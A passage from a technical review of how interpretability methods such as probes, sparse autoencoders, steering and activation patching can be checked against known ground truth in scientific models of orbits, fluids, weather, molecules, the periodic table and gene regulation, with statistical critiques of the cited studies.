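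The two theories predict different results for such an intervention. If researchers increase the force encoded in a Newtonian model's activations by 0.5, its predicted next position should shift by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, because Δ*t* is 0.2 in these simulations. Changing the encoded ellipse should have little effect. In a Keplerian model, changing the ellipse should change the predictions, while changing the force should do little. Raising *a* from 1.79 to 2.5 in the example above should increase the planet's predicted speed from 1.20 to 1.26, because *v*² = *GM*(2/*r* − 1/*a*). Either edit would create a combination of position, force and orbit that never occurs in the data, so researchers would have to start with small changes.

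If the interventions confirmed the difference, the two models would be a valuable matched pair for calibration, because they would share the same basic design and task but only one would use force. A tool that reported the use of force in both would give a false positive, and one that failed to detect it in the short-context model would give a false negative. Researchers could train many such pairs from different random starting points, but they would have to repeat the interventions on each pair, because a short context doesn't guarantee that a model uses Newton's method.

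Another way to create known cases is to train a model to encode a chosen quantity. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) added a readout to an orbit model of about the same size as the original and trained the model so that the readout could recover angular momentum, which stays constant along each orbit. The model didn't use the readout when forecasting, but its average squared error over five training runs fell from 0.86 to 0.14 AU², with an improvement in all five. A version trained to encode a quantity that changes along the orbit had a higher average error of 2.02 AU², but it beat the angular-momentum version in two of the five runs. Angular momentum was therefore decodable by design, but the evidence that this particular quantity improved the forecasts is modest.

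Christou and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts didn't always follow physical laws more closely. Angular momentum drifted more in the version with the smallest position error than in one whose error was about three times as large.

### Testing which method a model uses

Researchers have already run the kind of test the orbit models need on a simpler system. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a weight on a spring. They considered three standard methods of calculation, each of which requires a different intermediate quantity. A linear multistep method combines several earlier points, while a Taylor expansion adds successively smaller corrections to the latest point. The matrix exponential gives the exact answer in one step. For position, this is

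*x*_next = *x* cos(ωΔ*t*) + (*v*/ω) sin(ωΔ*t*)

where ω is how fast the spring oscillates.

They asked whether each method's intermediate quantity was decodable, whether models that encoded it better also made better predictions, and how much of the variation in the activations it explained. Finally, they replaced activations with values calculated from the intermediate quantity alone and checked whether the model could still predict the motion.

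| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability (best R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with model performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variation in activations explained (best) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Models that beat guessing after the replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

All three quantities could be decoded, but the prediction errors after the replacement were about ten times smaller for the matrix exponential than for the other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the time step within the intermediate quantity to see whether the models would predict the motion for the new time step. This again worked best with the matrix exponential.

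They then created artificial activations using only the matrix exponential. The other two quantities could be decoded from these about as well as from the real models, even though they had not been used to create the activations. This shows directly that a model using one method can appear to use the others too, and the same check would suit the orbit models. The results were much weaker for springs that gradually lose energy, so the conclusion may not hold beyond the simplest case.

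### Steering a fluid model

Fluids are a harder test than orbits because their motion involves many interacting structures. Walrus, a large transformer from the research collaboration Polymathic AI, predicts how simulated fluids and other physical systems change over time. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) tried to steer its predictions.

They started with shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds and may roll up into vortices. They averaged Walrus's activations over simulations with vortices and subtracted the average over smooth ones:

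Δ = average(**a** | vortices) − average(**a** | smooth flow)

Subtracting this direction while Walrus ran removed vortices from its predictions, and adding it created vortices in a smooth flow. The second result is more informative because Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, and an intervention that suppressed all change could also have kept a flow smooth. Similar directions changed how much a fluid spread out or how fast the simulation progressed.

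The vortex direction also worked in systems that the team hadn't used to find it. In a simulation of colliding gases, it added rotating structures, mainly along shock fronts, where physicists would expect them. In a simulation of two reacting chemicals, it turned moving spots into spirals, although that system has no fluid vortices. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has a general representation of rotation. The chemical result is consistent with that explanation, but also with the direction representing spiral shapes rather than rotation.

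The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the steered flows are physically valid. In one test, subtracting the vortex direction should have flattened the pressure field but inverted it instead. A reversed vortex wouldn't explain this, since the pressure in a simple vortex is lowest at the centre whichever way it spins. The inversion disappeared when they averaged the direction over space, which removed information about where the vortices had been in the original simulations. The full direction may therefore have encoded the locations of particular vortices as well as a concept of rotation.

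Fear and colleagues judged the results mainly by looking at images, and compared steered flows with unsteered ones rather than with flows steered in random directions. A stricter test would check the steered flows against the equations of physics, which have no equivalent for a language model steered towards honesty. If a fluid can't be compressed, for example, the amount flowing into any small region must equal the amount flowing out. Researchers could measure how badly a steered prediction breaks this rule and compare that with Walrus's normal errors.

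A model can spread information about a physical quantity across many directions in its activations. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido et al., 2026) studied models trained on video, using clips of a rolling ball whose exact motion was known. Probes could accurately decode the ball's direction of motion from the middle layers, but changing the activations along one probe's direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees from the target. Changing them along dozens of directions reduced the error to less than half a degree. A tool that can find only single directions could therefore easily miss this information. Success was measured with probes rather than with the model's own predictions, so the experiment shows how widely the information is spread but not how the model uses it.

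### Searching for physics in thousands of features

In 2026, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, trained an SAE on one layer of Walrus and got more than 20,000 features. To decide which to examine, they used enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is rotating. In two dimensions, the local rotation, or vorticity, is

ω = ∂*v*_y/∂*x* − ∂*v*_x/∂*y*

and the enstrophy is half the integral of ω² over the whole area. Squaring means that clockwise and anticlockwise vortices both add to the total instead of cancelling out.

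Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared the features across simulations of shear flow with different settings. Some groups of features played similar roles in several simulations, as we would expect if they tracked something physical. But this consistency was intermittent, and the features didn't correspond neatly to the components physicists usually divide a flow into. Walrus's predictions also contained systematic errors, with energy and structures sometimes too spread out and sometimes too concentrated. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald linked some of these errors to changes in which features were active.

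The poor match could be due to either the tool or the model. Walrus may divide a flow in its own way, or the SAE may have split one physical component among many features. The component could also be in another layer. The successful steering is compatible with all three explanations, since a single steering direction can combine hundreds of SAE features.

Besides letting in chance matches, filtering by enstrophy can discard features that matter to the model's forecasts but have nothing to do with rotation. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, found such a feature in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which represents the atmosphere on a mesh of points around the globe. The feature was active at the same mesh points whatever the weather, even when the researchers shifted the weather patterns to other longitudes. Deleting it increased the error in two-day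 forecasts of a global measure of pressure patterns by 19%, while deleting another feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect.

Other GraphCast features do behave as their physical labels suggest. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that changing a feature associated with tropical cyclones altered the forecast in a physically consistent way. Gu and Last added controls to this kind of experiment, using seven storms whose central air pressure fell quickly as they strengthened. Returning a feature associated with rising moist air to its normal level reduced the predicted fall by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa), and doing the same to a feature associated with rotation near the surface reduced it by a median of 3.0 hPa. Resetting unrelated features that were active about as often changed it by less than 0.1 hPa.

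GraphCast tends to underestimate such storms, so Gu and Last also tried strengthening these features. Strengthening the rising-air feature cut the pressure error by a median of 51%, but only when they chose the best setting for each storm in hindsight. When they chose the setting using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, compared with 6.4 hPa without intervention. An ordinary statistical correction reduced the median error to 2.3 hPa. The feature affects the storm's predicted strength, but this doesn't mean it measures rising air. Gu and Last say their labels describe only statistical associations.

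Weather records also let researchers test how much an SAE's features depend on chance. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) trained five SAEs on the same GraphCast layer, changing only the random starting point. It compared their features with the recorded positions of 205 cyclones, using a score that is 1 if a feature is active exactly where the cyclones are. The best feature's median score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five SAEs. In one SAE, the best feature scored much higher than the next best, while in another the two scored almost the same. Researchers who trained only one SAE could have concluded either that GraphCast has a dedicated cyclone feature or that it has none, depending on the starting point.

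## Chemistry: molecules and the periodic table

In chemistry, software can supply the labels for scoring features, whereas scoring GraphCast's cyclone features required records of real storms. A program can search millions of molecules and mark every atom that belongs to a particular chemical group, and these labels follow exactly from the group's definition. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of features with thousands of concepts, although some will match by chance.

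### Molecules as text

Many chemical language models read molecules in SMILES, a notation from the 1980s. Letters stand for atoms, `=` for a double bond and `#` for a triple bond. The notation usually omits hydrogen. Parentheses enclose side branches, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. Lowercase letters mark aromatic atoms, which share electrons around a ring. Ethanol is `CCO`, acetic acid is `CC(=O)O` and benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, is `c1ccccc1`.

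The manual chapter *SMILES*, from the chemical software company Daylight, explains that a string represents a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. A program can start writing at any atom, so `CCO` and `OCC` both mean ethanol. Chemical software usually uses one standard version, called the canonical string.

SMARTS is a related language for describing patterns in molecules. The pattern `[OH]C=O` means an oxygen with one hydrogen, bonded to a carbon that has a double bond to another oxygen. It matches acetic acid but not ethanol. Daylight's *SMARTS Tutorial* explains that a pattern can also match a single atom by its surroundings. For example, `[$([OH]C=O)]` matches only the oxygen with the hydrogen. Both oxygens in acetic acid appear as `O` in the string, so a feature that responds to just one of them must depend on more than the letter.

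Software compares the pattern with the molecule, not with the string. The manual's chapter on patterns, *SMARTS*, uses benzene as an example. `C1=CC=CC=C1` and `c1ccccc1` are both valid SMILES strings for benzene, but the first doesn't match benzene when used as a SMARTS pattern, because it specifies non-aromatic carbons.

Once someone has written a pattern, labelling takes no laboratory work or human judgement. But chemists still have to choose which groups to include, and programs differ slightly in which rings they classify as aromatic. Some labels also make poor tests because they are too easy to detect. Chlorine, for example, normally appears as `Cl`, so a feature could detect it from one token.

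### Matching features to chemical groups

Three studies have used SMARTS to identify what SAE features represent in chemical models. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) examines SMI-TED, which compresses a molecule's string into 768 numbers and rebuilds the string from them. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) examines the researchers' own model, which was trained to predict the next token. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) examines MolFormer, which was trained to fill in hidden tokens.

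| | SMI-TED | Varadi's transformer | MolFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 6,144 | 2,048 to 8,192 per layer | 3,072 per layer |
| SMARTS patterns | 14 | 31 | 4,956 |
| Unit that gets a label | Molecule | Token | Atom |
| Baselines for the matches | Single neurons | Raw activations, principal components, random rotations | None reported |

Cohen and colleagues scored matches with F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it detects):

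F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best SAE feature beat the best neuron for all 14 groups, scoring between 0.57 and 1.00. The gap was widest for rare groups. For nitrates, which occur in 0.1% of molecules, the best feature scored 1.00 and the best neuron 0.06. For alkyl carbons, which occur in 88%, the scores were 0.945 and 0.938. Always answering "present" would also score 0.938 on molecules with that mix, so these two high scores are very weak evidence that the feature or the neuron detects alkyl carbons. The study doesn't give the share of all features that matched a group.

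Features outnumbered neurons eight to one, which gave the SAE more chances to produce a good match. Cohen and colleagues also reported the highest score from five test folds rather than the average. They acknowledge that the method needs stronger baselines than neurons.

Varadi and colleagues did compare their SAE with random directions. Their score measures how much more strongly a feature responds inside a chemical fragment than outside it:

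score = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × (mean inside − mean outside) / σ

Here *p* is the share of the molecule's tokens that belong to the fragment, and σ is the standard deviation of the feature's activation across the molecule. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is the ordinary correlation between activation and label. A perfect on-off detector would score 1 in any molecule that contains the fragment.

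The SAE scored highest for 25 of the 31 fragments. For chlorine on an aromatic ring, it scored 0.46, while the best axis of a randomly rotated set scored 0.02. The random axes scored highest for amides, ketones, isopropyl, tert-butyl and piperidine, and principal components scored highest for pyrimidine. For amides, the random axes scored 0.49 and the SAE scored 0.22.

Position in the string might explain two of these losses. Canonical strings often begin with isopropyl, `CC(C)`, or tert-butyl, `CC(C)(C)`, so a direction that responds near the start of any string would appear to detect these groups. The raw activations scored 0.00 for every fragment. A rotation only changes the axes, so it is unclear why random axes did so much better than the original ones, and the comparison may contain an error.

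Kenneth and colleagues ran a much wider search. They shortlisted 64 features for each pattern, tried seven activation thresholds, and kept the matches with an F1 of at least 0.5. They report the matches layer by layer rather than as an overall share. Up to layer 9, nearly half of the features responded mainly to atoms rather than to bonds, brackets or ring digits. In later layers, fewer features matched single types of atom and more matched atoms in particular surroundings, but features for whole groups showed no clear trend.

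Kenneth and colleagues also found that the SAE had features for small parts of molecules, such as C=O, C–N and C–O, rather than separate features for amides and carboxylic acids. An amide activates the C=O and C–N features, and a carboxylic acid activates the C=O and C–O features. If Varadi's SAE has similar features, this could explain its low score for amides. As with the chess model, searching for one feature per concept could underestimate what the SAE represents.

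Predicting the properties of drugs is another way to compare features with simple baselines. Chemists often use fingerprints, which list the fragments around each atom and need no neural network. On 30 tests of biological activity, Varadi's SAE features had an average error of 0.730, compared with 1.057 for the raw activations, so the SAE made the model's information easier to use. Fingerprints did better still, with an average error of 0.689.

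### Chance matches

An invented example shows how a large search can produce false matches. Suppose each of 4,956 patterns occurs in five of 1,000 molecules, and each of 3,072 features responds to five molecules at random. F1 reaches 0.5 if at least three of the five molecules coincide. For one feature and one pattern, the probability is about

C(5, 3) × C(995, 2) / C(1000, 5) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. That seems negligible, but there are 15.2 million pairs, so we should expect about nine matches from luck alone. If researchers then test those nine on another 1,000 molecules, the chance that any of them passes again is only about 5 in a million.

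Kenneth and colleagues used this safeguard, selecting matches on 250,000 molecules and checking them on another 250,000, so the matches that remained are unlikely to be due to luck. Cohen and colleagues' scores for rare groups are less reliable. Several are simple fractions, such as 2/3 for peroxides and 4/7 for phosphoric acids, which suggests that each test fold held only a few examples. For instance, a feature that detects one of two peroxides with no false positives scores 2/3.

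The same study reports a feature that responds to three compounds that all act on opioid receptors, although one has a rather different structure from the other two. The team found it by searching the features for the set of molecules with the most drug targets in common. Such a search is likely to turn up some small set that shares targets by chance, so a real test would be whether the feature also responds to new opioid compounds.

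Cohen and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict toxicity from the SAE features and found that 19 of them were significant predictors at the 5% level. They took this as a sign that the SAE had concentrated the relevant information. But even if none of the 6,144 features were related to toxicity, a valid test would flag about 307. Ordinary significance tests are also unreliable here because the data contained fewer molecules (3,742) than features.

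Some scores favour rare concepts even without a large search. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a problem with a common measure of selectivity, which divides a token's frequency when a feature is active by its frequency overall. Suppose a feature is active *F* times in a text of *N* tokens and catches all *n* occurrences of a rare token. The score is

(*n*/*F*) / (*n*/*N*) = *N*/*F*

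which doesn't depend on *n*. A feature can therefore look highly selective on the basis of a handful of cases. The twelve features that this measure first ranked highest had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text.

Statisticians can also control the false discovery rate, the share of reported matches that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes doing this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that keep the correlations between features but carry no extra information about the label. If the copies produce many matches, a similar number of the real features' matches are probably false.

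Held-out molecules contain the same confounds, so a feature that responds to the start of the string will match isopropyl there too. Kenneth and colleagues also split their molecules at random rather than by family, so molecules with the same core structure may have ended up in both sets.

A good match on new data also doesn't show that a feature affects the output. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested SAEs on an image model, using labelled photographs of birds. Larger SAEs of one type matched the labels better, but changing the matched features didn't affect the concepts as it should have.

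### Chemistry or the order of the text

SMILES is unusually good for separating a concept from a confound, because researchers can rewrite a string by starting at another atom, which changes the text but not the molecule or its chemical groups.

Varadi and colleagues did this and measured what fraction of the features active for either string were active for both. The table shows the results for their smallest and largest SAEs.

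| Layer | 2,048 features | 8,192 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The high overlap in the first layer is weak evidence of chemical knowledge, since both strings contain mostly the same tokens. In the last layer, of the largest SAE's features that were active for at least one of the two strings, only 22% were active for both. Part of this change is legitimate, because the model predicts one token at a time and at any atom has access only to the preceding text, so a different starting point gives it different information. The model was also trained only on canonical strings.

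MolFormer reads the whole string at once, but Kenneth and colleagues found that many of its features track position. One feature, for example, responds more strongly to carbon nearer the end of the string. Such features were most common in the early layers. The team also compared about 100,000 rewritten strings with their canonical versions. Rewriting a string, which leaves the molecule the same, changed the features more than adding errors that made the string chemically impossible. By this measure, the features followed the order of the text more closely than the molecule. But the comparison is uneven, because most errors changed only a token or two, while rewriting could reorder the whole string.

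Mirror-image molecules would make a sharper test. Chemists call the two arrangements around an atom R and S, and SMILES distinguishes them with `@` and `@@`. The correct mark depends on the order in which the string lists the neighbouring atoms, so `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` and `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` are the same form of the amino acid alanine. A feature that is active on both strings could represent the arrangement, while one that is active on only one of them probably responds to the mark.

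*From Syntax to Semantics* (2026) reports that chemical models learn these marks abruptly. Accuracy on them jumps, and the models become much more confident about R and S. Copies of a model saved before and after the jump could serve as a pair of test cases, since they have the same design but only the later one has learned the concept well.

### Changing features inside the models

Cohen and colleagues set features to zero and let SMI-TED rebuild the molecule. Zeroing one feature replaced a carbonyl group with a chain of carbon atoms, as expected from its label. Zeroing 749 of the 2,501 features they tested (30%) turned at least some molecules into different, valid ones, but changing single neurons never did.

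This shows that many features influence the output, but not that their labels are right. Cohen and colleagues give examples where the expected group disappeared, but don't count how often this happened. The comparison with neurons is also uneven, because they switched features off but only set neurons to their average values. Random changes of the same size would be a fairer control.

Varadi and colleagues tested attention heads by removing them. To close a ring, the model has to write the same digit that opened it. One head directed 31% of its attention to the correct opening digit, and removing it reduced the share of valid molecules to 80%, compared with 90% when the team removed random heads. Another head directed only 3% of its attention there, but removing it reduced the share to 25%. Researchers who had looked only at attention would have missed the more important head.

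They also trained a probe to predict how many more bonds an atom could form. The probe was 99% accurate, but pushing the activations along its direction had little effect. Even the strongest push they reported raised the odds of a triple bond relative to a single bond by only about 6% and changed few of the model's choices. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the model uses this direction to choose bonds.

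Kenneth and colleagues tested the position features by running MolFormer on rewritten strings and replacing these features' activations with values from the canonical strings. Replacing them in layers 1 and 3 greatly reduced the differences in later layers, and adding layer 6 almost eliminated them. However, replacing them in layer 1 alone increased the differences in layer 3. The position features therefore affect later processing, but patching an equal number of other features would be needed to show whether the effect is specific to them. The study didn't patch the features that matched chemical groups, so it doesn't establish that MolFormer uses those.

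### The periodic table in a language model

General-purpose language models also learn chemistry, and questions about the periodic table have exact answers, unlike questions about deception. Each element has an atomic number, a group (its column in the table) and a period (its row). Researchers can confirm that a model has learned these facts by asking it for them.

*The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) studied Meta's Llama models using prompts about the first 50 elements. In the middle layers, probes could recover an element's group about as well from prompts about its atomic number as from prompts about the group itself. In later layers, the group became harder to recover from the atomic-number prompts.

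They proposed that the model arranges the elements in a spiral. If *r* is the atomic number and *g* the group, an element's position is

(cos θ, sin θ, *r*), with θ = 2π*g*/18

An element's atomic number sets its height on the spiral and its group sets its angle, so elements in the same column of the periodic table lie directly above one another. Magnesium, number 12 in group 2, is at (0.77, 0.64, 12), and calcium, number 20 in the same group, is at (0.77, 0.64, 20). In a second version, the spiral widens as the atomic number increases.

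To test a shape, Lei and Cooper tried to construct an element's activations from its position on that shape:

1. They set one element aside, such as magnesium, and recorded the activations for the others at layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They used principal components to shorten each list of activations.
2. They fitted a linear map, *W* and *b*, from these shorter lists to positions on the spiral.
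3. They started from the average list, *h̄*, and shifted it towards the missing element's position, *f*:

   *h*_new = *h̄* + *W*⁺(*f* − (*Wh̄* + *b*))

Here *W*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *W*. It gives the smallest change in the activations that produces the required change in position.
4. They converted the result back to a full list of activations and inserted it at the last token of "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element". They then checked which number the model produced.

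So the constructed activations contained nothing from the model's own activations for the missing element. The table shows how often the model's answer was within 2 of the correct atomic number and the R² of its answers.

| Shape | Within 2 | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Widening spiral | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral | 70% | 0.76 |
| Grid of atomic number, group and period | 48% | 0.81 |
| Straight line (atomic number only) | 38% | 0.89 |
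| Spiral with shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 |
| Line with shuffled atomic numbers | 10% | 0.01 |
| Widening spiral, prompts about plain numbers | 48% | −0.49 |

Random guessing would be within 2 about 10% of the time, so the spirals did far better than chance. Shuffling the angles reduced the score to 20%, below the straight line's score, which suggests the group adds information. The grid is the fairest comparison because it also uses three coordinates, and it did clearly worse than either spiral.

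By R², however, the straight line was best. R² weights large errors heavily, so the line probably put most elements roughly in the right place, while the spirals placed more of them accurately but made some bigger mistakes. Lei and Cooper prefer the "within 2" measure because the model's representations of numbers are reliably close together only when the numbers are. That is reasonable, but the case for the spiral depends on that choice of measure. They also compared several shapes on the same 50 elements and shuffled each kind of label only once, so repeating the test with many shuffles would make the result more convincing.

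The model's way of representing numbers could also produce some of this structure. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that language models represent ordinary numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Lei and Cooper checked for this by fitting the widening spiral to prompts about the numbers 1 to 50 that didn't mention elements. The model's answers were within 2 for 24 of 50 numbers, compared with 36 of 50 elements. The periodic table therefore seems to add something, but a more direct control would fit the number helix to the activations for elements and compare its fit with the spiral's.

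The intervention shows that the model can use activations constructed from the spiral, but it doesn't show that the model uses the group to work out the atomic number. The angle may help to identify the element, after which the model recalls the number. Researchers could test this by changing the angle while keeping the height the same. If the two coordinates work separately, the model's answer about the group should change but not its answer about the atomic number.

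The intervention's success also depends on the layer. With the widening spiral, the average error fell through the early layers, levelled off by layer 20 and rose sharply after layer 30. The rise came from answers that weren't numbers, which Lei and Cooper counted as errors of 50. They had replaced the activations at only one token, and they suggest that by then other tokens had already determined what the model would write. Later layers may also do less with this kind of factual information. A failed intervention in a late layer therefore doesn't show that the spiral is absent there.

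## Cell biology: gene regulation tested against perturbation experiments

Cell biologists can switch off a gene in living cells and record which other genes become more or less active. The results show the effects of a change, which evolutionary trees and chemical labels do not. Researchers can therefore use these experiments to test whether an interpretability tool has found a cause or only a correlation.

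### Reading genes one cell at a time

Most cells in a body carry the same genes but use them to different degrees. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, and biologists call the amount of RNA the gene's expression. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the expression of thousands of genes in each cell. scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on these measurements, scGPT from about 33 million cells and Geneformer from about 30 million. Both treat each gene as a token. scGPT also receives each gene's expression, while Geneformer receives the cell's genes in order of expression. Both learn by filling in hidden parts of their input.

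Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the expression of particular genes, known as their targets. Researchers hoped to infer which genes regulate which from the models' attention. If Geneformer takes a lot of information from gene A when it processes gene B, perhaps A regulates B.

But A would also help the model predict B if a third gene, C, controlled both. Suppose the expression of A and of B each equals that of C plus independent noise with a quarter of C's variance. The correlation between A and B is then 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, yet silencing A would leave B unchanged. Silencing C would change both.

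Biologists can check this with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which silences a chosen gene by guiding a protein to it. The protein stops the cell from copying the gene into RNA. Because biologists choose which gene to silence, a common cause like C can't explain the changes that follow. One dataset, which Replogle and colleagues published in 2022, covers 2,024 silenced genes and more than 640,000 cells from K562, a human leukaemia cell line.

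The changes can still be indirect, since silencing A may affect B, which then affects D. For direct targets, researchers use databases such as TRRUST, which collects pairs of transcription factors and targets from published research. TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true pairs, and some of its entries may come from studies of genes whose expression rises and falls together.

### Attention compared with simple properties of genes

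Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ran 37 analyses with 153 statistical tests on scGPT and Geneformer. The data came from four cell types and two kinds of perturbation, gene silencing and gene activation.

For each silenced gene, the main test ranks all the other genes by how strongly Geneformer's attention links them to it. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a gene whose expression changed ranks above one whose expression didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Kendiukhov compared attention with the correlation between two genes' expression and with properties of individual genes. The table shows the results for K562 and for RPE1, a retinal cell line.

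| Basis for the ranking | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with the silenced gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Average expression | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance of expression | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Gene-level properties combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |

Ranking genes by variance gives the same order whichever gene the biologists silenced, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. It still easily beat ranking them by attention. Some genes probably respond to almost any disturbance, and changes in strongly expressed genes are easier to detect.

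Kendiukhov then tested whether attention adds anything to these simple properties. Adding attention to the combined model changed its score by −0.0004 across 559,720 gene pairs in K562, and by +0.0001 in RPE1. Attention had looked clearly better than correlation in RPE1, apparently only because it follows the gene-level properties more closely. On the data described as gene activation, attention scored 0.55 and correlation scored 0.65.

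A researcher who compared attention only with guessing would have taken the score of 0.704 as evidence that Geneformer had learned gene regulation, which would have been a false positive.

Attention does match some established biology. In Geneformer, attention identified interacting protein pairs best in the first layer, with an AUROC of 0.64. The match with TRRUST instead rose from 0.56 in the first layer to 0.75 in layer 15. Controlling for the correlation between paired genes left 97% of the match with TRRUST, but in a separate analysis of layer 13, controlling for the expression of individual genes removed about 76% of the above-chance match. Attention may therefore depend largely on which genes tend to appear in TRRUST, rather than on which transcription factor controls which target. Repeating the analysis on an untrained Geneformer would show how much of the pattern across layers comes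 from training.

Kendiukhov acknowledges that there is no positive control to show that these tests would detect causal regulation if a model had learned it. This is a real concern because even programs designed to infer regulatory networks barely beat guessing on brain tissue. GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 scored 0.523 and 0.526 against the databases, and attention scored 0.524. Attention's low score may therefore reflect the databases being a poor reference.

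### Removing the heads that match known regulation

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well each matched TRRUST, removed the top-ranked heads, and repeated the perturbation test. The table gives the drop in AUROC from 0.704.

| Heads removed | Best matches with TRRUST | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Removing the best-matching heads never caused a statistically significant drop, while removing 20 random heads had a small but significant effect. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But removing 50 random heads did almost nothing (last row), which makes this conclusion doubtful. The effect of removing 20 may depend on which heads were chosen.

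The way Kendiukhov measured the effect may also have hidden it. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged, which is suspicious because removing heads alters the model's activations. The original score of 0.704 comes from the attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov also scored the altered models from layer 13, changes to later layers could not have affected the result. TRRUST matches are strongest in late layers, so the test may have been unable to detect the effect of removing many of the best-matching heads.

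These heads did affect the model's own output. When Kendiukhov replaced their attention with equal weights, the output changed about 23 times as much as it did for random heads. The experiment therefore suggests that one way of predicting perturbations doesn't need these heads, but it doesn't imply that Geneformer leaves them unused.

### Why patching one component at a time can mislead

Researchers often use activation patching to rank a network's components by how much each one affects the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the results can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and measure the effect. Even with perfect measurements, the ranking can be wrong because the usual procedure tests each component separately, so an attention head can look dispensable when other heads do the same job.

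Suppose a network has three components, A, B and C. A and B do the same job, and they add 1 to the output if either or both work. C independently adds 0.2, so the full output is 1.2. Researchers can remove one component from the working network, or switch off all three and restore one.

| Component | Drop when removed alone | Gain when restored alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
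| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Removing A or B alone has no effect, as with the two copies of an input in the earlier example, so C ranks first even though A and B together produce most of the output. Restoring components puts A and B first but counts their shared contribution twice. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that replacing activations in a working network can miss important neurons when the network has redundancy.

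The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average of what a component adds, taken across every order in which researchers could restore the components. A adds 1 if it is restored before B and 0 if it is restored after, so its value is 0.5. The components' Shapley values always add up to the total effect.

In the evaluation's supplement, Kendiukhov derives the error that results from restoring components one at a time. Apart from measurement noise, it is

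*m*ᵢ − φᵢ = −Σ μ(*S*)/|*S*|, over all groups *S* of two or more components that include *i*

Here *m*ᵢ is the effect of restoring component *i* alone, φᵢ is its Shapley value, and |*S*| is the number of components in the group. The interaction μ(*S*) is the part of the group's effect that its smaller subgroups don't explain. For A and B, μ(*S*) is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The error for A is therefore −(−1)/2 = 0.5, which is the difference between 1 and 0.5 in the table.

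Researchers can look for this problem by comparing the total effect with the sum of the separate effects:

*R* = total effect − Σ*m*ᵢ

In the example, *R* is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 for removal and 1.2 − 2.2 = −1 for restoration. A large *R* shows that components interact. They may also interact when *R* is zero, since positive and negative interactions can cancel.

Kendiukhov calculated *R* for 16 patching experiments on scGPT, using data from immune, kidney and lung cells. In 10 of them, *R* was larger than measurement error could explain. The median lower limit on the size of *R* was 72.5% of the total effect. Under the mildest assumption about interactions, Kendiukhov could guarantee the order of only 6.7% of the pairs of components. The experiments don't establish the rest of the ranking, though it may be correct.

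Shapley values can't distinguish components that back each other up from components that are both needed. If the network needed both A and B, each would again get 0.5, although removing either would now destroy the output and restoring either alone would recover none of it. Only the separate removal and restoration tests can tell the two cases apart. Exact Shapley values are also impractical to calculate for large networks, so researchers have to sample orders at random. Testing every pair of Geneformer's 324 heads would take 52,326 experiments and could still miss a group of three that back one another up.

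The mathematics applies to any network, including language models, but Kendiukhov measured the size of the problem only in scGPT.

### Features for pathways but few for regulation

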